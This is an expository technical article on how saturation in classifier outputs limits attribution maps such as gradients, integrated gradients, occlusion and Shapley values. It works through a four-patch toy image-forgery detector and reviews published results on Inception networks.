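# Saturated classifier outputs and the limits of attribution maps

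## Classifier scores, attribution maps and three kinds of saturation

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input to a machine-learning model, meant to show how much that part contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or square patches, and software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap. Most common methods work on a trained model and explain one prediction at a time.

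An online marketplace might use a detector to screen the photographs buyers attach to reviews and refund claims. If the detector labels nearly every photograph "real", a moderator who has to defend one of those labels may ask for a heatmap showing the reason for it. The detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) had this problem and labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs real. The software will nearly always produce a heatmap, but it is harder to tell whether the heatmap carries any information, partly because a "real" label may not depend on any particular feature of the photograph. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) reports more diffuse maps on authentic faces for some of its detectors and suggests that the label there may depend on the absence of local anomalies. This is only a hint, because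 it comes from four sample images. A map can also be weak because of the arithmetic in the model's last step, or because of the shape of the function that the model computes.

### From logit to probability

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. In a two-way detector the sigmoid function then turns the logit $z$ into a probability:

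$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If a positive logit favours "fake", four values give the following.

| Logit | Probability of "fake" | Slope of the sigmoid there |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |

Raising the logit from −8 to −5 adds about 0.006 to the probability of "fake", while raising it from 0 to 3 adds 0.45. Both increases multiply the odds of "fake" by twenty, so the evidence shifts equally even though the changes in probability are very different.

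A classifier with several classes has one logit per class and uses the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, to convert them to probabilities. With two classes, this equals the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. A class's probability can therefore fall because another class's logit rose, even if its own logit didn't change.

An attribution method explains a single number, which can be a logit or a softmax probability. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit throughout. Below, $f(x)$ is the score the user has picked, and $x_i$ is part $i$ of an input with $d$ parts.

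### The methods

The cheapest map is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when part $i$ changes a little. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the part's own value, giving $x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. Each needs one backward pass through the network, and each depends only on the slope of $f$ at the image itself.

Integrated gradients adds a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black or blurred image. The method takes the gradient at many points on the straight line from baseline to image, averages it, and multiplies by the distance each part has travelled:

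$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Big[ \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(\ell(\alpha)\big) \, d\alpha \Big] \cdot (x_i - x'_i), \qquad \ell(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, x' + \alpha\, x$$

Here $\ell(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to image, and $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for part $i$. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey. The construction buys a property known as completeness: the scores in the map add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

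$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$. The proof takes two steps. Along the line, $f$ is a function of the single variable $\alpha$, and by the chain rule its derivative is the sum over parts of gradient times distance. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the endpoints, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It follows that when the model gives image and baseline nearly the same score, the positive and negative entries must nearly cancel.

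Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, since only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for the baseline the user chose.

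Occlusion dispenses with gradients. It covers one patch $p$ with a replacement (grey, black or a blur) and records how far the score falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion does not satisfy completeness. In the product example, replacing either part with zeros lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each part receives an attribution of 1. The map therefore sums to 2, although replacing both parts lowers the score by only 1.

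RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, covers many parts at once. It makes $N$ copies of the image under random masks, scores each copy, and averages the masks with those scores as weights:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x^{(n)}) \, z_i^{(n)}$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th masked copy, $z_i^{(n)}$ is how visible part $i$ is in it, and $p$ is the probability that a part stays visible. A part ranks high when the copies that keep it score high. The weights are scores, not changes in score, so each copy's contribution to the map has the same sign as its score.

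Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present and baseline values fill the rest. Writing $D$ for the set of all $d$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

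The weighted sum equals the average change in the score when part $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the parts. The result satisfies completeness. Occlusion uses only the term in which part $i$ is revealed last. Exact computation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so practical tools use sampling.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also scores masked copies $x_z$ of the image, then fits a simple linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the results by minimising

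$$\sum_z \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(x_z) - g(z) \big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits, and the fitted coefficients form the attribution map. With one particular choice of weights and no penalty, the coefficients equal the Shapley values, but LIME's own weights do not give this result.

Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of coarse grids of activations, $A^k$. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

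$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero, and software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the map is blank, with zero in every cell. If it is positive anywhere, the usual display step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes, so a viewer can no longer tell whether the original values were large or tiny.

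Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output $f(x)$ and passes it backwards. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Common variants add a small constant to the denominator, which would otherwise cause trouble near zero. This basic rule conserves $f(x)$ itself. Sarpong and Commey count the method among those that satisfy completeness, but a sum equal to $f(x)$ matches the difference from a baseline only when the baseline's score is zero.

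### Three kinds of saturation

Writers on attribution use "saturation" for conditions that have little in common except a disappointing heatmap.

Output saturation occurs in the sigmoid or softmax, when the probability is so close to 0 or 1 that large changes in the logit barely move it. For example, if blurring a patch shifts the logit from −8 to −5, the probability only rises from 0.0003 to 0.007. An attribution map of the probability will therefore have tiny values. Explaining the logit instead solves this, because blurring the same patch changes the logit by 3.

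In local saturation, the explained score itself is flat near the input, or stays the same when any single part is removed, but it changes under larger or joint changes. Nielsen and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. For every $x$ above 1, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. At $x = 3$, a small change in $x$ leaves the score unchanged, but reducing $x$ to 0 lowers the score to 0. The function has no sigmoid, so switching to the logit cannot help. Comparing the input with a distant point can help. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns the input an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in score.

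The plateau does not have to be perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the gradient is about 0.034 and the output differs from its value at the baseline $x = 0$ by about 0.993. Integrated gradients again recovers the full difference.

With two parts the same flatness defeats occlusion too. Take $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1). Removing either part leaves the score at 1, and removing both sends it to 0. Occlusion one part at a time therefore gives both parts zero, while Shapley values and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each of them 1/2. (*Saliency Maps* describes a very similar two-neuron example but places the plateau at 1 in the ReLU layer. The ReLU layer flattens at 0, and the plateau at 1 appears only after the subtraction.)

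A decision is near-constant when a model gives almost all of a set of inputs the same class and the perturbations used to explain it seldom change that class. An example is the detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. As patches are removed from one of those photographs, its logit might vary between −8 and −5, so that it is neither squashed nor flat but never comes near zero. An attribution map can then record the variation accurately but give the moderator very little information about a verdict that no available change would reverse. Using the logit or a longer path from a baseline does not solve this problem. The user needs a different detector, or images on which the detector changes its answer. Kuturin and colleagues repeated their measurements on a second detector.

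The conditions can occur together, and the vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Kuturin and colleagues describe their failed maps as maps of "a saturated output", but they had explained the raw logit, before any sigmoid. Elsewhere in the same work, they more accurately describe a nearly constant negative logit. A reader who took "saturated output" literally would try to remove a sigmoid that was never in the calculation. Sarpong and Commey illustrate gradient saturation with a sigmoid-shaped curve that could equally illustrate output saturation.

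A few forward passes are usually enough to distinguish the three kinds of saturation. If the logit changes but the probability does not, the output is saturated. If removing any single patch leaves the logit unchanged but removing several together changes it, the saturation is local. Identifying a near-constant decision requires counting how many verdicts differ across the whole set of images and how many flip under the masks.

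### Measuring a map

Nobody has a true attribution to check a map against, so evaluators use indirect tests. A deletion test removes the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's score changes. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the mean drop from the original score as regions are removed in ranked order. If a logit of 2 becomes 1, then 0, then −1 over three removals, the drops are 1, 2 and 3, and the AOPC is 2.

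A known weakness of deletion is that the score may fall only because a photograph with a grey or blurred hole in it resembles nothing in the training data. Sarpong and Commey credit this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed retraining the model on images with the parts already removed. Retraining controls for the problem but requires a full training run for every point on the curve.

Other measures compare the map with a reference region, such as the mask of the area that someone edited.

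- Relevance mass is the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the region, $\sum_{i \in M} \max(\phi_i, 0) \, / \, \sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0)$ for a region $M$, a ratio with no value when the map is empty, that is, when no score in it is above zero.
- Pixel average precision treats every pixel as a separate decision: it ranks the pixels by score, notes at each pixel of the region what fraction of the ranking so far lies inside, and averages those fractions.
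- The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the region, and reports how often it does over a set of images.

All of these metrics measure how well a map matches the mask, which can differ from how accurately it reflects the model. If a detector reacts to compression traces in the background, a perfectly accurate map of its behavior would score badly on each metric.

Localisation tests such as the pointing game are also easy to pass by luck. A map of random noise wins at a rate close to the fraction of the image that the target region covers, and if editors tend to alter the middle of a photograph, a blob at the centre does far better. Kuturin and colleagues therefore include random noise, a centred blob and the image's edges in every run as trivial controls, which are maps made without using the model. They accept a map as an explanation only if deleting what it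 highlights moves the logit further than deleting what the best control highlights. The comparison is image by image, and the 95% interval for the difference must stay above zero. They regard the rule as necessary but not sufficient, because passing it shows only that a map beat a blind guess under one deletion method.

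## A four-patch detector worked by hand

The detector in this section is a constructed example, small enough that a reader can check every map against the weights that produced the score. It divides a photograph into four patches and registers only whether each patch is present (1) or removed (0). Its logit for "fake" is

$$z = -8 + 2x_1 + x_2.$$

Patch 1 might hold a strong trace of editing and patch 2 a weaker one. Patches 3 and 4 have no effect, so the four combinations of patches 1 and 2 cover all sixteen cases.

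| Present among patches 1 and 2 | Logit | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | 0.00669 |
| Patch 1 only | −6 | 0.00247 |
| Patch 2 only | −7 | 0.00091 |
| Neither | −8 | 0.00034 |

With every patch in place, the detector gives a 99.3% probability that the photograph is real. No combination of patches brings the logit close to 0, where the decision would change. The example therefore has output saturation and a near-constant decision. It has no local saturation, because removing either of the first two patches moves the logit by that patch's full weight.

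### The maps on both scales

On the logit scale, all the methods agree. The gradient is (2, 1, 0, 0). Occluding patch 1 lowers the logit by 2, from −5 to −7, and occluding patch 2 lowers it by 1, to −6. The Shapley value of patch 1 is also 2, because revealing it adds 2 whether it comes before or after patch 2.

On the probability scale the answers diverge. Occluding patch 1 lowers the probability of "fake" by 0.00578 and occluding patch 2 lowers it by 0.00422. For the Shapley value of patch 1, revealing it first raises the probability by 0.00214 and revealing it second raises it by 0.00578, which average to 0.00396. The same two steps for patch 2 are 0.00058 and 0.00422, with an average of 0.00240. The two Shapley values add up to 0.00636, the difference between the full photograph and the empty one. (All figures come from unrounded probabilities.)

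| Method | Logit, patches 1 and 2 | Probability, patches 1 and 2 | Ratio on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 1 | 0.01330 and 0.00665 | 2.00 |
| Occlusion | 2 and 1 | 0.00578 and 0.00422 | 1.37 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 1 | 0.00396 and 0.00240 | 1.65 |
| Integrated gradients, all patches removed as baseline | 2 and 1 | 0.00424 and 0.00212 | 2.00 |

Patches 3 and 4 score zero throughout. The probability scores are hundreds of times smaller than the logit scores, and occlusion and Shapley values also change the ratio between patches 1 and 2. Occlusion narrows the gap most because it removes each patch from the full photograph, where the sigmoid is steepest in this example. Its two scores add up to 0.01000, well over the 0.00636 that the patches together add to the probability.

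A patch's score on the probability scale also depends on the other patches. If the original photograph had lacked patch 2, patch 1 would still score 2 on the logit, but its probability score would drop to 0.00214. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives the general result for simple regression models that a feature's Shapley value does not depend on the other features on the log-odds (logit) scale but depends on all of them on the probability scale.

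Another difference arises when a method averages over several possible fillings for a removed part, whereas the toy detector has only one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log odds gives 2, a probability of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.74, or log odds of 1.05. Two programs using the same model and fillings could therefore disagree if one averages before the sigmoid and the other after it.

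### The factor p(1 − p)

The shrinkage of the gradient follows from the shape of the sigmoid. Differentiating $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \cdot \frac{e^{-z}}{1 + e^{-z}} = p(1 - p),$$

and the chain rule then gives, for every part $i$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1 - p)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 1/4. For the photograph above, it is 0.00669 × 0.99331 = 0.00665, so the probability gradient is about 150 times smaller than the logit gradient. The same factor multiplies every patch's gradient, so in exact arithmetic the ranking of the patches and the ratios between their gradients don't change, however extreme the probability.

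The flattening also affects occlusion, even though occlusion takes finite steps. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes a medical triage note containing two warning signs, either of which would justify the model's decision. Removing one might lower the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The odds would fall by a factor of more than five, while a map of the probability would show a change of only 0.046.

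Occlusion scores rank the patches in the same order for the logit and the probability, because the sigmoid always increases. The patch whose removal leaves the lowest logit also leaves the lowest probability. Shapley rankings can differ between the two once three or more patches interact. For example, one patch may add 3 to the logit far out in the flat tail of the sigmoid, while another adds 1 near the middle of the curve. The first patch then ranks higher for the logit, but the second ranks higher for the probability.

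The factor also varies between photographs. At a logit of 0 it is 0.25, about 38 times its value at −5, so an average of probability gradients over a benchmark mostly reflects the few images with logits near 0. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a similar effect in summaries of many predictions, where converting the explanations from log odds to probability changed which features ranked as most important.

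*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that with a softmax over several classes, the gradient also contains terms from the other logits. Those terms can change the ranking.

Taking the logarithm of the probability removes only the $p$ from the factor $p(1-p)$. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.993 for "fake". For "real", the class the detector chose, the slope has a magnitude of only 0.00669. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in tracing a language model's answers back to its training documents. The gradient of the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, vanishes as the model becomes confident, but the gradient of a loss based on log odds does not.

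### When the factor rounds to zero

Computers store probabilities with a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which makes $1 - 2^{-24}$ the largest value below 1. Any probability within half that gap of 1 rounds to exactly 1. For a large logit, $1 - p$ is close to $e^{-z}$, so the rounding occurs when

$$e^{-z} < 2^{-25}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad z > 25 \ln 2 \approx 17.3.$$

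A program that evaluates $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ literally reaches 1 at a slightly lower logit, about 16.6, because the denominator rounds to 1 first. The standard 16-bit format has 11 significant bits, which lowers the thresholds to 8.3 and, for the literal formula, 7.6. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has only 8 significant bits and reaches 1 at a logit of about 6.

Once the stored probability equals 1, a program that computes $p(1 - p)$ from it gets zero. Multiplying every entry of the logit gradient by zero gives a blank map, which loses the ranking that a positive factor would preserve. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) similarly reports all-zero gradient-times-input maps for a heavily saturated hand-built network.

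Floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1, so whether a map is blank can depend on which class it explains. Suppose the constant in the toy detector were −12 instead of −8, and the program stored probabilities in the standard 16-bit format. The four logits for "fake" become −9, −10, −11 and −12. The probabilities of "real" run from 0.99988 to 0.999994, and all four round to 1, so the gradient, occlusion and Shapley maps for "real" are blank. The probabilities of "fake" run from 0.000123 down to 0.000006 and remain distinct, so the maps for "fake" still rank patch 1 above patch 2. In exact arithmetic, the two sets of maps would differ only in sign.

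A user who has only the probabilities can try to convert them back into logits, but this cannot recover the lost digits. Programs usually clip the probabilities first to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Delaunay clips at 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits the recovered logits to between −9.21 and 9.21. For the detector with the constant −12, the full photograph keeps its logit of −9 and the other three cases all become −9.21. Occlusion then gives both patches a score of 0.21, when the correct scores are 2 and 1. For the language models in Delaunay's audit, limits of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 produced almost identical rankings. The results could be worse for a detector with more extreme outputs, so it is safest to save the logits while the model runs.

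### How large a score can be

Some of these maps must be small, and an evaluator can find out how small before computing them. Suppose the outputs for the original image and all the perturbed versions a method uses lie between $m$ and $m + e$.

An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs in the band, so its absolute value is at most $e$. A Shapley value is an average of such differences over all orders of revealing the parts, so $|\phi_i| \le e$ too.

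The argument also applies to estimates that average over a random sample of orders. In the four-patch example, the band is 0.00636 wide on the probability scale, and the largest score under either method is 0.00578. On the logit scale, the band is 3 wide and the largest score is 2. If a detector's probability of "real" stays between 0.99 and 1 whatever the masks cover, neither method can give any patch a score above 0.01. The limit does not apply to RISE, because it averages the detector's outputs instead of the differences between them.

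Gradients have no such limit. The probability gradient for patch 1 is 0.0133, about twice the width of the band. It is this large because it extends the slope at the full photograph over a whole unit of $x_1$, while the true curve flattens on the way down.

For integrated gradients the band limits only the sum, through completeness. Individual scores can be far larger if they cancel. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{e}{2} \sin\big(k(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

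at the point (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The output stays between $-e/2$ and $e/2$ everywhere. On the straight line from the baseline to the point, $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the output is 0 all the way. The gradient on that line is nevertheless $(ek/2, -ek/2)$, and since each input travels a distance of 1, these are also the integrated gradients. With $e = 0.01$ and $k = 2000$, the two inputs score 10 and −10 for an output that never moves by more than 0.01. The Shapley values for the same points are 0.0047 and −0.0047.

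The function is contrived, but Miglani and colleagues measured a similar cancellation in Inception-v3, an image classifier. They split the line from baseline to image at the point where the logit had completed 99% of its rise. The rest of the line can add only 1% to the sum of the map, but its absolute scores added up to 1.6 times those from the first part, on average over 2,500 images. So when the output is nearly constant, occlusion scores and Shapley values must be small, but an integrated gradients map can contain large scores that nearly cancel.

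In the four-patch example, nothing cancels because patches 1 and 2 both raise the logit at every point on the line. Each of their scores therefore lies between zero and the total.

### The constant behind the verdict

The moderator wants to know why the detector classified the photograph as real. Its logit is −8 + 2 + 1 = −5, and the constant, −8, is the only term that favours "real". Before any patch is included, the odds that the photograph is fake are 1 to 2,981. Patch 1 multiplies those odds by 7.4 and patch 2 by 2.7, which brings them to 1 to 148, so both patches count against the verdict. A map for "real" has the same scores with minus signs, (−2, −1, 0, 0). It has no positive relevance, so it counts as an empty map.

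No patch can receive credit for the −8. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the −8 does not appear in the gradient or in integrated gradients. Occlusion subtracts one logit from another, and both contain the −8, so it cancels. It also cancels in every bracket of the Shapley formula. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* states the general rule that adding a constant to the game leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

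These methods divide up the difference between two outputs, so anything the outputs share cancels out. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the Shapley-based method SHAP, defines SHAP values this way, as changes in the expected prediction. The linear model behind LIME and SHAP includes the shared constant as $\phi_0$, the baseline's score, which is −8 here. But a heatmap doesn't show $\phi_0$ because it belongs to no patch.

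Changing only the constant shows how much a map can miss.

| Constant | Logit, all patches | Verdict, all patches | Verdict, no patches | Logit map | Probability occlusion, patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −5 | real | real | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.0058 |
| −1 | 2 | fake | real | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 11 | fake | fake | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.00011 |

The three detectors have identical logit maps, but the patches determine the verdict only in the middle one. The first and third give opposite verdicts on the same photograph, and neither verdict would change if every patch were removed.

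Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace the problem to the number of parameters. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and one constant, known as the bias, so a map with $D$ numbers cannot summarise it. They also show that in a network with one hidden layer, the gradient stays the same however much the output bias changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, is also designed never to assign importance to bias terms.

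The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the whole output, including the constant, among the patches. Here it divides −5 in proportion to the contributions 2 and 1, giving patch 1 a score of −3.33 and patch 2 a score of −1.67. This is worse than leaving the constant out, because a reader would conclude that both patches count against "fake", although each one raises its logit. If the rule treats the bias as one more input, the patches get back their scores of 2 and 1, and the −8 goes to the bias, which is not part of the image.

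Srinivas and Fleuret choose the second kind of accounting. They prove that the output of a ReLU network equals the inputs times their gradients plus the biases times their gradients. For the toy detector, this gives 3 + (−8) = −5, which is the full output. Their method, FullGrad, turns this sum into a heatmap. This works for convolutional layers because they apply their biases at every position in the image. The bias of a fully connected layer, the kind that usually produces the final score, has no position, and FullGrad drops it, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out. The toy detector's −8 would therefore be missing from the heatmap, even though FullGrad was designed to account for biases.

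In a deep network, though, the bias part of the output can vary with the image, because it depends on which ReLU units are active. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites a finding that the bias term alone gave over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 classes of small images. A constant would give every image the same answer and score 1%. A plain gradient map therefore leaves out some evidence about the image, and only the part of the bias term that never varies resembles the −8.

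Some real classifiers include such a constant on purpose. The networks in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) have no biases in their converted layers, so the pixel contributions add up to the network's output for a class. The classifier then adds a fixed offset of $\log(1/(C - 1))$ before the sigmoid, where $C$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the offset is −6.9, and a class with no evidence for it gets a probability of 0.001. The offset is meant to make the network rely on positive evidence for the correct class. As a result, the answer "not this class" requires no evidence, much like the toy detector's answer "real". The contribution map leaves out the offset here too, but readers can take it into account because the designers chose its value.

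With an ordinary detector, the closest equivalent to the −8 is the score of the fully masked image. This score needs careful interpretation because the detector is still scoring an image, in this case a grey rectangle. It may classify the rectangle as real because of its built-in constant, because smooth grey surfaces were typical of real photographs in training, or because of properties that masking doesn't remove, such as the image's dimensions. The moderator can tell from the score that the verdict stays the same without the patches, but not why.

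Choosing a different baseline changes the comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Suppose the traces in patches 1 and 2 could be stronger and take the value 4. A photograph with both traces at that strength would have a logit of −8 + 8 + 4 = 4, and the detector would call it fake. With that photograph as the baseline, integrated gradients on the logit gives patch 1 a score of −6 and patch 2 a score of −3, which add up to the difference of −9 between the two logits. The map now shows that the detector calls this photograph real and the other one fake because this one has weaker traces. The −8 cancels again, but the two photographs now get different verdicts, and the patches fully account for the difference. A moderator could use this explanation if a suitable fake photograph exists.

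### What rescaling hides

In the table of three constants, one sign of the −8 in the probability maps is how small the scores are. Occluding patch 1 changes the probability by 0.0058 when the constant is −8 and by 0.38 when it is −1, which is 66 times as much. Rescaling each map by its own largest score removes this difference, giving patch 1 a brightness of 1 in both maps. Patch 2 then has a brightness of 0.73 with the constant −8 and 0.39 with the constant −1, so the heatmap is brighter for the detector whose verdict no patch can change.

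Programs often take absolute values as well, as Srinivas and Fleuret note. In the toy example, this turns the map for "real", (−2, −1, 0, 0), into the map for "fake". The moderator who asked why the photograph is real would see patch 1 at full brightness and could easily mistake the strongest evidence of editing for the reason the detector classified the photograph as real. Rescaling can also make noise look important. If the only nonzero scores in a map are rounding errors of about 0.00000006, the largest of them also appears at full brightness. Three numbers beside the heatmap would expose all of these cases: the photograph's score (−5), the baseline's score (−8), and the largest score in the map before rescaling.

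## Inception networks: flat at the image, steep on the way to it

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) made saturation a known problem for attribution maps. It examined Inception, an accurate 22-layer Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network gave one photograph of a camera a softmax score of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it.

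Either the network relied on those areas or the gradient was a poor guide to what it relied on. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need them. Most of the large gradients in the altered photograph still lay outside the camera.

### Thirty photographs from black to full brightness

Sundararajan and colleagues next took thirty random ImageNet photographs, multiplied every pixel by a number $\alpha$ between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and plotted the softmax score of each photograph's top class against $\alpha$. All thirty curves flattened before full brightness, most at around $\alpha = 0.2$, so a typical photograph had nearly its final score at a fifth of its brightness.

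The ceiling on probabilities cannot explain all of this, because the curves also flattened for photographs whose final score was well below 1. The logits flattened too, and so did the activations inside the network. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance between the activations for a dimmed photograph and those for the original was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ passed 0.6. (Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so 0 means they point the same way.) The network therefore had local saturation, which switching from the probability to the logit could not remove.

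Vanishing gradients are known to hamper training, but the researchers hypothesize that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned those features, when the photograph is already far from the decision boundary. This would explain how the network can be so flat and still accurate. They also found flat stretches in other networks. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, the flat stretch was short, from about $\alpha = 0.9$ to 1.

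Dimming the image tests only one direction of change, though. A network insensitive to overall brightness would produce a flat curve even if its output still had large gradients with respect to individual pixels.

### From the slope at the image to the average slope

The earlier example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has the same shape as the Inception curves, and its slope is $5e^{-5x}$.

| $x$ | Output | Slope |
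|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.4 | 0.865 | 0.677 |
| 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

A gradient map at $x = 1$ uses only the last row. Integrated gradients averages the slopes over the whole path, which recovers the full rise of 0.993. Nearly two thirds of that rise happens in the first fifth of the path.

A program has to approximate the average from a limited number of points, and a coarse grid can miss a short, steep stretch. Taking the slope at the end of each of five equal steps gives 0.578, while 50 steps give 0.944 and 200 steps give 0.981. The user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the map with the actual difference in output, since completeness requires the two to be equal.

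In the camera photograph, the gradients were largest at low $\alpha$ and lay on the camera. As $\alpha$ rose, they shrank almost to zero and the area above the camera became more important. An average over all values of $\alpha$ therefore mainly reflects the camera pixels. The black image had a softmax score near 0, so the attributions in the map added up to almost the full score of the photograph.

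The same study has a small language example, where the path scales the vectors that represent the words. After "the shareholders claimed more", a language model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which would suggest that the word hardly mattered. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and the scores for all the words added up to 0.5322.

Sundararajan and colleagues also ran two tests on photographs. In the first, they blacked out the 10% of pixels that each method scored highest. On average over 150 photographs, this lowered the class score further with integrated gradients than with the plain gradient. In the second, they used another 100 photographs and measured the share of each method's scores that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. The share was larger for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient in 82 of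 the photographs, and the average difference over all 100 was 8.4 percentage points. They had picked these 100 photographs because blacking out the box lowered the class score a lot, so the object did affect the network's output.

### The flat part dominates the map

Averaging over the path includes both the steep part and the flat part. Miglani and colleagues measured how much each part contributes to maps explaining the logit in Inception-v3, a later version of the network. For one photograph of a harvester, the logit made most of its rise by $\alpha = 0.33$ and then stayed nearly constant. They cut each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed a separate map for each side. Because of completeness, the scores before the cut add up to 90% of the difference in output and the scores after it to 10%.

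In the one-input example above, the cut falls at $x = 0.449$ and the flat part adds only 0.099 to the score. But in a photograph, the flat part can contain large scores that cancel each other out, as the earlier figure for a cut at 99% showed. The table gives the averages for the cut at 90%.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cut on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
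| Total absolute score, flat part divided by steep part | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Cosine similarity, steep part and full map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, flat part and full map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity, steep part and flat part | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

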